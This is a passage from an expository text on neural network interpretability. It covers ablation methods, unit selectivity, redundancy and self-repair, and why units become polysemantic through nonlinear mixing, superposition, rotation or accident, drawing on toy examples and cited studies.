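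## Does silencing a unit show what it does?

If only one unit in an image classifier detects dogs, removing it should make the classifier worse at recognising dogs. Researchers call this an ablation. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of interpretability methods, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) point out that an ablation, unlike a tuning curve or a correlation, can show that a unit's activity affects the model's behaviour.

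### What to put in the unit's place

Later layers take the unit's activation as input, so an investigator who silences the unit has to choose a replacement value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input.

The choice of replacement value matters for the invented film-review unit, r = 6A + 4B − 10AB, where A is 1 if the sentence contains a negation, B is 1 if it contains an unfavourable adjective, and each is 0 otherwise. The unit's mean activation is 2.5 if the four kinds of sentence are equally common. In the last column, the replacement value is the unit's activation on the same sentence with the negation added or removed.

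| Sentence | Normal activation | Zero | Mean | Negation swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| The film was not good | 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The film was terrible | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The film was not terrible | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |

Zero ablation has no effect on the two favourable reviews, because the unit's activation was already zero. Mean ablation gives all four sentences a weak signal of an unfavourable verdict, so later layers receive the wrong signal for the favourable ones. The swap reverses the signal every time, which makes it a good test of how the unit uses negation. But the effect of resampling depends on which input supplies the new value. If "not good" receives the value for "terrible", the activation only falls from 6 to 4.

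Zero ablation assumes that 0 means "no signal", which is reasonable for a ReLU unit that is silent on most inputs. Mean ablation assumes that the average is neutral, though the unit may never take that value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared the two in image classifiers with ReLU units and found that mean ablation did more damage.

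Zero isn't always the safer choice, because it can be far from the neutral value, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, so its neutral value is 4. A false statement puts the unit 1 below neutral, while setting it to zero puts it 4 below. "Removing" the unit therefore signals falsehood four times as strongly as a false statement does.

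### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the units that look easiest to explain are also the most important. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. The score is 1 if the unit responds to a single class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them.

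Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

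*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test on AlexNet and ResNet18, but also measured how much accuracy fell for each class. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

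The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over classes. Losses of 23 and 15 points in two classes out of 365 lower the average by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points. A unit can therefore be very important for a few classes and look unimportant overall. For more than half of the units in this network's last convolutional layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but a good guide to its largest effect on any one class.

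Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random direction, like those in the BERT experiment, did to its own. This comparison is needed because the worst of 365 classes will always show some damage. It was still hard to predict which class would suffer most. A classifier that used the units' selectivity for every class got this right for 38 percent of units in networks it had not seen, which is far better than chance.

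These studies didn't quite compare pure units with mixed ones, because a polysemantic unit can count as highly selective. For example, a unit that responds equally to two unrelated ImageNet classes and to none of the other 998 has a selectivity of 0.998.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective units at all. Instead of removing units from a finished network, they changed what the network was trained to minimise:

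loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity)

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. In a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and dropped further when selectivity went below 0.10. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by roughly 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity harmed every network tested.

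Selectivity might have moved from single units into weighted sums of them. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums and found that these had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. In those layers, the class information may only have spread across more units. The experiment shows that a network can learn to work without selective units, but an ordinary network that has them may still depend on them, as the AlexNet did on its bed unit.

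### Tests on language models

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) later ran similar tests on language models, using neurons selective for one sense of an ambiguous word, such as "match" or "light". In models with up to 345 million parameters, mean-ablating these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating matched groups of other neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1, and the changes were tiny in absolute terms. As in the vision networks, the damage was small but specific. In GPT-2, removing the neurons for one sense raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.55 on sentences that used that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the other sense.

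*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) also found that the effect of removing neurons depended on model size. It removed neurons selective for the agent of a sentence, the person or thing that performs the action. The two smaller models got slightly worse at identifying agents (by 2.9 and 1.9 percent), but the two larger ones improved (by 1.9 and 14.4 percent). The paper suggests that larger models have redundant or interfering representations, though the scores alone can't establish this.

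Effects are much larger when researchers choose neurons by their estimated influence instead of their tuning. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated every MLP neuron's influence and selected the top 0.1 percent. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from a slightly altered problem that had a different answer. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9 percent on average, compared with 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

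This is strong evidence that large models have groups of neurons with fairly separate roles, mostly in the middle and later layers. But the evidence is about groups rather than single neurons (0.1 percent of the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would be about 459), and each domain is very broad. It also doesn't show that a neuron's tuning predicts its role, because the neurons weren't selected by their tuning.

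The method used to select neurons can determine the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) removed neurons that seemed selective for Chinese or English from 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model. When the English neurons were removed, the difference between the languages was indistinguishable from zero in 12 models. Which language's neurons could be located, and how cleanly, depended on the measure of importance.

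Researchers need to compare the damage from silencing a chosen unit with the damage from silencing random ones. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that removing hidden states linked to syntax lowered accuracy on grammar tests, but removing random ones lowered it about as much.

### When removing a unit changes little

Suppose units U and V both have an activation of 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 otherwise. Later units combine them into a signal for a plural verb:

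signal = ReLU(U + V) − ReLU(U + V − 1)

| Units removed | U + V for a plural subject | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| U | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| V | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| U and V | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Removing either unit alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the model's ability to handle plurals. Someone who tested one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither is involved.

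Suppose unit U responds to both plurals and French text, and no other unit responds to French. Removing U damages the model's French but leaves its handling of plurals intact, because other units also handle plurals. The investigator would then call U a French unit and miss its role in plurals.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found real redundancy of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. Six neurons in six different layers promote words that start with a vowel after the article "an". To measure their effects, Shilov and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities p and the new ones q:

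KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If a model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50 percent, and 4.6 means it has fallen to about 1 percent.

They first removed almost all the other MLP neurons in those six layers, which left the predictions nearly intact, with a mean divergence of 0.06. They then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons. Removing any single neuron left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. One of the six could produce most of the group's effect alone, yet removing it made almost no difference while the others remained. Not every group is this redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence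 from 0.05 to 7.37.

Later layers can also compensate for a removal, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to teach a network to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found self-repair when single attention heads were removed, though it was incomplete and noisy.

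Self-repair can occur without a backup unit switching on. Suppose unit P adds 4 to the logit of a token, and a later unit Q always subtracts half of what P adds, leaving a net contribution of 2. Removing P also removes Q's subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 4. Q seems to have repaired half of the damage, although it followed the same rule throughout. The ablation correctly measures P's total effect, which is 2, but understates its direct effect, which is 4.

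Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair works like this. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and varied the activations of the one or two neurons that mattered most in each model. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions they examined, 68 responded reliably, and their contributions changed roughly linearly. Of these 68, 52 opposed the main signal, as Q does. However, the experiment covered only one task, and they had picked directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

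*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that when attention heads are removed, other components compensate both by suppressing the right answer less and by supporting it more. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, increased support accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits recovered. When twenty or more were removed, the effect of increased support was at least twice as large as that of weakened suppression.

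To find redundant units, an investigator has to remove several together, but the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) avoids testing every pair by removing the units already known to matter and then measuring the others again. Units that have become more important are likely backups. Räuker and colleagues also describe the Shapley value, which averages a unit's importance over different sets of other removed units. It gives U and V each half the credit for plurals, but it doesn't show how they work together.

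### When removing a unit changes a lot

A large effect can be just as hard to interpret. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a handful of neurons can cripple models with 70 billion parameters, while masking up to 1,000 neurons chosen by other criteria makes them only modestly worse. In vision-language models, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that removing a few critical neurons made the output meaningless whatever the input. These neurons are clearly necessary, but a model's total failure without them doesn't show what they represent. The same problem arose in the microprocessor study, where removing certain transistors stopped all three games.

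Silencing a unit is easier to interpret when it causes more specific damage, but silencing a mixed unit can damage several functions at once. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B has few neurons for Chinese alone, and that 57.6 percent of its Chinese neurons belong to a group that also serves Japanese. An investigator who removed these neurons and tested only Chinese would wrongly label them as specific to Chinese.

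Damage to several functions after a unit is removed doesn't prove that the unit has mixed selectivity. Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to signs on a white background, and the network became much worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The images that activate the unit most suggest that it responds to a single visual pattern shared by all three classes, although the damage alone would make it seem to represent three unrelated things.

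### Testing a description of a mixed unit

Ablation is more useful for testing a description of a unit than for producing one. The film-review unit, for example, might be described as "responds to negation" or "responds to an unfavourable verdict". If the model uses the unit's output, the first description predicts that zero ablation will change the model's judgement of "not good" and "not terrible", and the second predicts changes for "not good" and "terrible". The test can distinguish the two only if the investigator measures the effects on "good", "not good", "terrible" and "not terrible" separately, because the average damage could be the same under both descriptions.

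As in a tuning experiment, the investigator needs to have thought of both properties beforehand. If units are redundant, they also have to be removed in combination, so the number of tests is the number of property combinations times the number of unit combinations.

Ablation can also supply the causal evidence that Barez and colleagues require before calling a unit polysemantic. An investigator could remove the unit that responds to dog noses and metal poles, then test the network separately on images of dogs and images of poles. Worse performance on both would show that the network uses both responses. If performance fell only on dogs, the response to poles might have no function, or another unit might do the same job. To find out, the investigator would have to identify that other unit and remove it too.

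## Why do networks mix signals, and which causes make a unit hard to explain?

An ablation can confirm that a network uses both of a unit's responses, but it doesn't show why the unit has both. The reason affects what an investigator should do next. A change of axes will separate a layer's features if they merely lie at an angle to its units, but not if the layer has more features than units. Mixing could also be useful for computation, an accident of training or a result of depth, and some units may have no short description.

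### Combinations that a readout needs

In the earlier film-review sentences, A is a negation and B is an unfavourable adjective. Each can be present or absent, which gives four conditions and 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them into two groups. One division separates sentences with a negation from those without, and another separates unfavourable verdicts from favourable ones. Suppose a later part of the network can only compare a weighted sum of the units with a threshold.

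If the effects of A and B on every unit simply add, any weighted sum of the units has the same form:

S = c₀ + c₁A + c₂B

Whatever the coefficients are,

S(0,0) + S(1,1) = S(0,1) + S(1,0)

To pick out the unfavourable verdicts, S would have to be above the threshold for (0,1) and (1,0) and below it for the other two conditions. This is impossible because the right-hand side of the equation would then be larger than the left. The reverse division is impossible for the same reason, but the other 14 are possible. Adding one unit that responds to the product A·B makes all 16 possible, because A + B − 2AB is 1 when exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise.

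With more variables, additive units allow a rapidly shrinking share of the divisions.

| Yes/no variables | Conditions | Possible divisions | Divisions that additive units allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 (41%) |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 (3%) |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 (0.002%) |

The units' activations in each condition define a point in a space with one axis per unit. K yes/no variables give 2ᴷ conditions, and if the units are additive, the points for these conditions span at most K dimensions, however many units there are. Nonlinear mixing can spread the points over as many as 2ᴷ − 1 dimensions. At that maximum, a thresholded weighted sum of the activations can separate the conditions into any two groups. Rigotti and colleagues used this argument to explain the high dimensionality of the neural activity they recorded in monkeys.

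The argument gives a reason for units to respond to combinations, but not for those combinations to be hard to describe. Four units that each respond to one of the four conditions also allow all 16 divisions, and each unit can be described in one line. However, the number of units this solution needs doubles with each added binary variable. Ten variables give 1,024 conditions, so 100 such units would not respond to 924 of them, whereas 100 units that respond to varied mixtures of the variables could produce a different pattern for every condition.

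High dimensionality also doesn't prove that training produced the mixing for this purpose. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, describes a relevant result by Hänni and colleagues. In a suitable MLP layer with random weights, a weighted sum of the activations can already detect whether any given pair of input features is present, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A decoder can therefore find a combination that the network never uses.

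### The cost in generalisation

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains cross-condition generalisation with an example in which a decoder learns to tell red triangles from red circles and is then tested on blue ones. If shape and colour have separate, additive effects on the units, the four patterns of activity form a parallelogram, such as a square. Switching from triangle to circle then changes the activity in the same way for both colours, so the decoder also works on blue shapes.

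Nonlinear mixing disturbs this. Suppose one unit has activation 1 for circles, a second has activation 1 for blue shapes, and a third has activation g for red circles and blue triangles. Each unit is 0 otherwise. To separate the red shapes by the widest margin, a decoder adds g times the third unit's activation to the first unit's and classifies a shape as a circle if the sum is above (1 + g²)/2.

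| g | Threshold | Score of blue triangle | Score of blue circle | Result on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | both right |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 | both right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | undecided |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 | both wrong |

Without noise, any g above zero allows all 16 divisions, so a modest amount of nonlinear mixing gives full flexibility without destroying generalisation. But when g is small, the two divisions it makes possible depend on a small difference in activity, which noise can easily hide. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes the same range. Random patterns of activity are flexible but generalise badly, one-dimensional patterns generalise well but are inflexible, and representations with a separate direction for each variable lie in between.

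Recordings from brains are consistent with a trade-off between dimensionality and generalisation. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that high-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity before a movement, and that decoders then generalised less well. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, cells selective for context in one set of stimuli were at first no more likely than other cells to be selective for it in a second set. After learning, cells' selectivity for context in the two sets was correlated at 0.37. How mixed a cell looks can therefore depend on the stage of learning.

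Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. According to Shi and colleagues, Orhan and Ma calculated in 2015 that one kind of additive mixing made a linear decoder less accurate at estimating two stimuli from a population of neurons. In their examples, this mixing reduced accuracy more than halving the neurons' responsiveness did. They suggested that mixing may suit tasks that need a function of the stimuli rather than each stimulus separately.

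If networks mix signals because computation requires it, units are better described by conjunctions of variables, since a rotation (a new set of axes at right angles to one another) can't reduce every axis to one variable. With five yes/no variables and full dimensionality, 5 of the 31 dimensions can carry the variables, and the other 26 carry only interactions between them. Some of those interactions may have simple names, such as "unfavourable verdict", but this isn't guaranteed.

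### More features than dimensions

A layer with m units has an activation space of m dimensions. If features are directions in that space, at most m of them can be at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer represents more than m features, so some of their directions overlap.

Five features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. With the first feature along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate responds to the five features with weights of

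cos 0° = 1, cos 72° = 0.31, cos 144° = −0.81, cos 216° = −0.81, cos 288° = 0.31

All five features affect this coordinate, the first most strongly. A unit that outputs it will look polysemantic, and no rotation can give each feature its own axis, because there are five features and only two axes.

The network can still read the first feature by subtracting 0.31 from the coordinate and applying a ReLU.

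| Features present | Horizontal coordinate | After subtraction and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.31 (false alarm) |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0 (missed) |

The readout works when a feature occurs alone but can fail when two occur together. If each feature is present independently in 1 percent of inputs, 98 percent of the inputs with any feature have just one. If each is present in 30 percent, that share falls to 43 percent. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

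Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked which features should share dimensions. They measured the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies, its capacity, as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the vector of the units' weights for feature i. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2. The total can't exceed the number of dimensions, so once a layer has used all its capacity, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

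Their toy network has to output Σ vᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its importance. It has fewer units than features, and each unit squares a weighted sum of the features. A unit that handles two features equally outputs

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

The last term is an error that is nonzero only when both features are present. If features are sparse, the error is rare and sharing the unit does little harm.

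The best allocation of dimensions depends on the features' kurtosis k, the measure used earlier to find units that promote only a few tokens. If k is above 3, features with an importance above some value λ get a whole dimension each, those below 2λ/(k − 1) get none, and those in between share dimensions. The value of λ depends on how many dimensions are available. If a feature is present a fraction p of the time, is +1 or −1 equally often when present, and is 0 otherwise, then k is 1/p. At p = 0.2, features with an importance between λ/2 and λ share dimensions. At p = 0.01, the lower limit falls to about λ/50, so many more features can share. If p is a third or more, no features share, and the less important ones are not represented.

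In this model, mixing mainly affects features of intermediate importance. That would be a problem for interpretability, because the features easiest to isolate would also be the easiest to notice without looking inside the network. But even an important feature may not get its own unit. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every capacity unchanged, so a feature with a capacity of 1 can still be spread over many units.

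A network with fewer units than features doesn't always share units between them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a network with 50 units had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When trained to minimise squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more heavily, it used 5 to 7 units for each feature, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. The numbers of units and features were the same, so the training objective determined whether units became mixed.

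Superposition and useful computation can also occur in the same unit. Hänni and colleagues designed a layer in which each ReLU unit adds up a random subset of yes/no features and subtracts 1, so it is active when at least two of them are present. Averaging the units connected to both features in a pair shows whether that pair is present. A unit connected to 30 features responds to 435 pairs. Its top examples would look very varied, even though "at least two of these 30 features are present" describes exactly when it is active. This is a mathematical construction, and nobody has shown that training a language model leads to it.

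If a shortage of dimensions causes the mixing, the remedy is a dictionary with more directions than the layer has units. Researchers look for one by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. But more directions may not be enough. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that features that often occur together can remain mixed in the dictionary.

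How well features can be recovered also depends on the readout method. Suppose two features share one axis in opposite directions, and each is present independently in 5 percent of inputs. A ReLU for each direction recovers about 95 percent of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers only 50 percent. A researcher who used a linear decoder could wrongly conclude that the layer represents neither feature well.

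### Features that don't line up with units

Units can look mixed even when the layer has plenty of dimensions. Suppose it represents two features f₁ and f₂ at right angles, but 45 degrees away from its two units:

u₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (f₂ − f₁)/√2

Both units respond to both features, but no information is lost, because (u₁ − u₂)/√2 equals f₁ and (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals f₂.

Little in the residual stream ties features to individual coordinates. Attention and MLP blocks read from and write to the stream through weight matrices, so one could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match and leave the model's output unchanged, apart from details of the normalisation. This fits the BERT result of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Rotating the activations inside an MLP block generally does change what the block computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Arbitrary rotation is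 therefore a better explanation for mixed coordinates of the stream than for mixed MLP units.

Some constraints favour a separate unit for each variable. Ostojic and Fusi mention requiring activity to be non-negative while also penalising it. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the penalty is the average of u₁² + u₂². With one unit per feature, the penalty is 1. The rotated units need an offset to keep u₂ from becoming negative, which raises the penalty to 1.5. ReLU outputs can't be negative either, so penalising activity during training could also encourage single-feature units in a network.

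The same kind of penalty can also mix features by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own, which they call incidental polysemanticity. At the start of training, each feature happens to have a slightly stronger connection to one unit than to the others. The penalty shrinks each feature's weaker connections until only the strongest remains, so two unrelated features that start with the same strongest unit may end up sharing it.

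With n features and m units, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and any pair has a 1/m chance of starting with the same strongest unit. In half of those pairs the two connections have the same sign, so the features interfere and one of them has to move. In the other half the signs are opposite. The unit's value then goes up for one feature and down for the other, a ReLU in the output removes the negative part, and sharing costs nothing. This leaves about

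n²/4m

polysemantic units. For 256 features, that is 64 units out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096, and simulations fit the formula well.

The simulations presented one feature at a time. If two features with opposite signs often occurred together, they would cancel out, and training would favor separating them. Most pairs of unrelated features probably occur together only rarely, but how often they do could greatly affect how many accidentally mixed units remain after training.

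A rotation should fully separate features that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the units. It doesn't help when two features share one axis, but describing positive and negative activations separately does, as Choi and colleagues did for gated units. If units often mix features by accident, changing the initial weights or the training procedure might produce a network that is easier to interpret and performs just as well. Lecomte and colleagues call for more research on how much performance a network would lose by avoiding polysemanticity.

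### Mixtures of mixtures

A deep unit receives the outputs of earlier units, many of which may already be mixed. If two of its inputs each respond to two unrelated things, the deep unit may respond to all four. Nonlinear effects can grow faster. A gated unit multiplies two weighted sums, so it can depend on pairs of properties in its input. A gated unit in the next layer can depend on groups of four, and after five layers a unit can depend on groups of 32.

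Later layers can also remove mixing. If one unit responds equally to dog noses and metal poles and another responds only to poles, a later unit can subtract the second unit's response from the first's and respond only to noses. Earlier findings fit this better than a steady build-up of mixing with depth. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found dedicated neurons in the middle layers rather than the early ones, and explanation scores in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose again in later layers.

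Greater depth reliably puts more computation between a unit and the text, so the unit's response may be a simple function of the units that feed it but a very complicated function of the words. The natural remedy is to describe the unit in terms of features in the preceding layers, as one could describe the film-review unit once an earlier unit represents the verdict. This works only if we can describe those features too.

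A unit may also be hard to explain because it corrects errors in other units. When a network computes with overlapping features over many layers, small errors from interference can accumulate. Hänni and colleagues therefore propose a deep network that alternates between computing layers and error-correcting layers. A unit in an error-correcting layer might respond to many unrelated features because it corrects errors in all of them. Even an accurate list of those features wouldn't explain what the unit does. The argument is a proof sketch about a designed network, so it shows only that such units could exist.

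### Units with no short description

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that a short explanation exists. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if the model's behaviour could be compressed that far, a much smaller model should have been enough. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago. They add that compression loses the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

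A unit that is either on or off and depends on 20 yes/no properties has a response table with 2²⁰ entries, which takes about 131 kilobytes to write down. Almost none of the possible tables can be described in under a kilobyte, because there are vastly more tables than descriptions that short. But trained units aren't random tables. If a ReLU unit read the 20 properties directly, its 20 weights and one bias would describe it completely. We can't tell from this count how much closer a real late unit is to that simple case than to a random table.

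The comparison between a terabyte and a paragraph is also a weaker objection for single units than for whole models. Compressing a terabyte to a kilobyte means shrinking it a billionfold. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, and a kilobyte of description for each of its 458,752 MLP units would total about 459 megabytes, only about 35 times smaller. Nobody could keep so many descriptions in mind, but an investigator may need only a few at a time.

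A short description can also rely on what the reader already knows. "Responds to pedestrians" is short and may be accurate, even if the network needs millions of weights to recognise a pedestrian. Hinton's remark shows that there is probably no short account of how the network recognises pedestrians, but there could still be one of what the unit detects, or of what the network does with the result. A description can rely on the reader's knowledge only for concepts that people have, and a network may use others.

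The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer. Even a description that scores 0.8 leaves 36 percent of the variance in a unit's activations unexplained, and the unexplained part may include the cases that matter most for safety. An investigator can search for inputs where the description fails, but a description that covers them all may be too long for a person to use.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Two readers of their essay questioned how clear that alternative is. One objected that representation engineering itself assumes that a concept keeps the same direction throughout the model. The other reported an experiment on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Thirteen of 15 learned features in layer 22 had almost no causal effect,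 but when the reader grouped features that were active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but if the result holds up, starting from small components can lead to the population patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

If a unit has no short description, neither a rotation nor a larger dictionary will produce one, and investigators would have to study the population of units or the model's behaviour instead. But a failed search doesn't prove that no short description exists. For example, Choi and colleagues described a last-layer unit that would probably have looked inexplicable after a single attempt.

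### Which evidence separates the causes

Almost every cause can produce mixed top examples. Even large numbers of polysemantic units aren't evidence of superposition specifically. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a layer representing more features than it has neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but that a layer can have polysemantic neurons without representing more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from rotation, from redundancy due to noise in training, and from a shortage of dimensions.

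Some apparent mixing may not need any of these explanations. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* points out that the inputs that activate a unit may share a word with several meanings. A unit that responds to "light" in sentences about lamps and in sentences about luggage seems to represent two concepts, but may just respond to the word. The paper notes that earlier studies of polysemanticity and superposition had not checked for this.

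The clearest sign of superposition would be recovering more features from a layer than it has dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* came fairly close with compound words in early layers. The sum of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other pairs of tokens, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. But Shi and colleagues note that the study didn't try to compare the number of features with the number of neurons, and that the neurons might represent conjunctions of finer features.

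Evidence from closer to the output is indirect. One theory of superposition predicts that a model's loss falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width of the residual stream, because features interfere less in wider models. Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted the losses of open language models and found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. They treated each token as a feature and examined only the final matrix that produces the logits, so their measurements don't show what happens in MLP units. Loss could also fall with width for other reasons.

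Widening a layer could show whether its units mix features because it has too few dimensions or by accident. With 256 features, the shortage ends once the layer has 256 units, but the formula for accidental mixing still predicts 64 polysemantic units at that width and 32 at double the width. Toy models show both patterns. In one synthetic experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, the feature directions became orthogonal as soon as there were as many dimensions as classes. In simulations of accidental mixing, polysemantic units remained at widths well beyond the number of features. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so nobody can tell at what width the shortage should end.

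Kong and colleagues (2026) tried a related change, splitting neurons into several with fewer connections each while keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On logic tasks, this made neurons less polysemantic and networks more accurate, especially where each neuron had the most features to handle. Random splits worked nearly as well. These results suggest that features were interfering with one another. However, extra neurons should also reduce accidental sharing, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

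Retraining a network from different random weights doesn't separate these causes well either. Accidental pairings should change between runs, but the arrangement of overlapping features might change too. Gurnee and colleagues found a low share of universal neurons in GPT-2 models, which is consistent with accidental pairings, overlapping features or an arbitrary rotation.

Computational use is easier to test, at least for a unit whose relevant variables are known. An investigator can replace the unit's activation with its best additive approximation and see whether the network still works. For the film-review unit, that approximation is 2.5 + A − B if all four kinds of sentence are equally common. The activations 0, 6, 4 and 0 for "good", "not good", "terrible" and "not terrible" become 2.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If the network then misjudges the reviews, it was using the interaction, and a description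 of the unit's function that omits the interaction is wrong. If nothing changes, the interaction may have been a side effect of the unit's threshold, or other units may carry the same information.

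## Can combinations of units be explained when single units cannot?

When a single unit is hard to describe, an investigator can try to describe the pattern of activity across many units instead. On this view, a variable corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space (a weighted sum of the units) or to a subspace spanned by several directions, so no single unit has to follow the variable. In monkeys' prefrontal cortex, for example, Rigotti and colleagues could read the task from a population of neurons even after removing each neuron's average preference for either task.

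He et al. compare the problem to a flock of birds, in which each bird steers towards the average heading of its neighbours. Nobody could find that rule by studying one bird. There is a more direct reason to study populations in artificial networks. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so later units can read a direction in activation space as easily as they can read a single unit.

### Two mixed units, two pure directions

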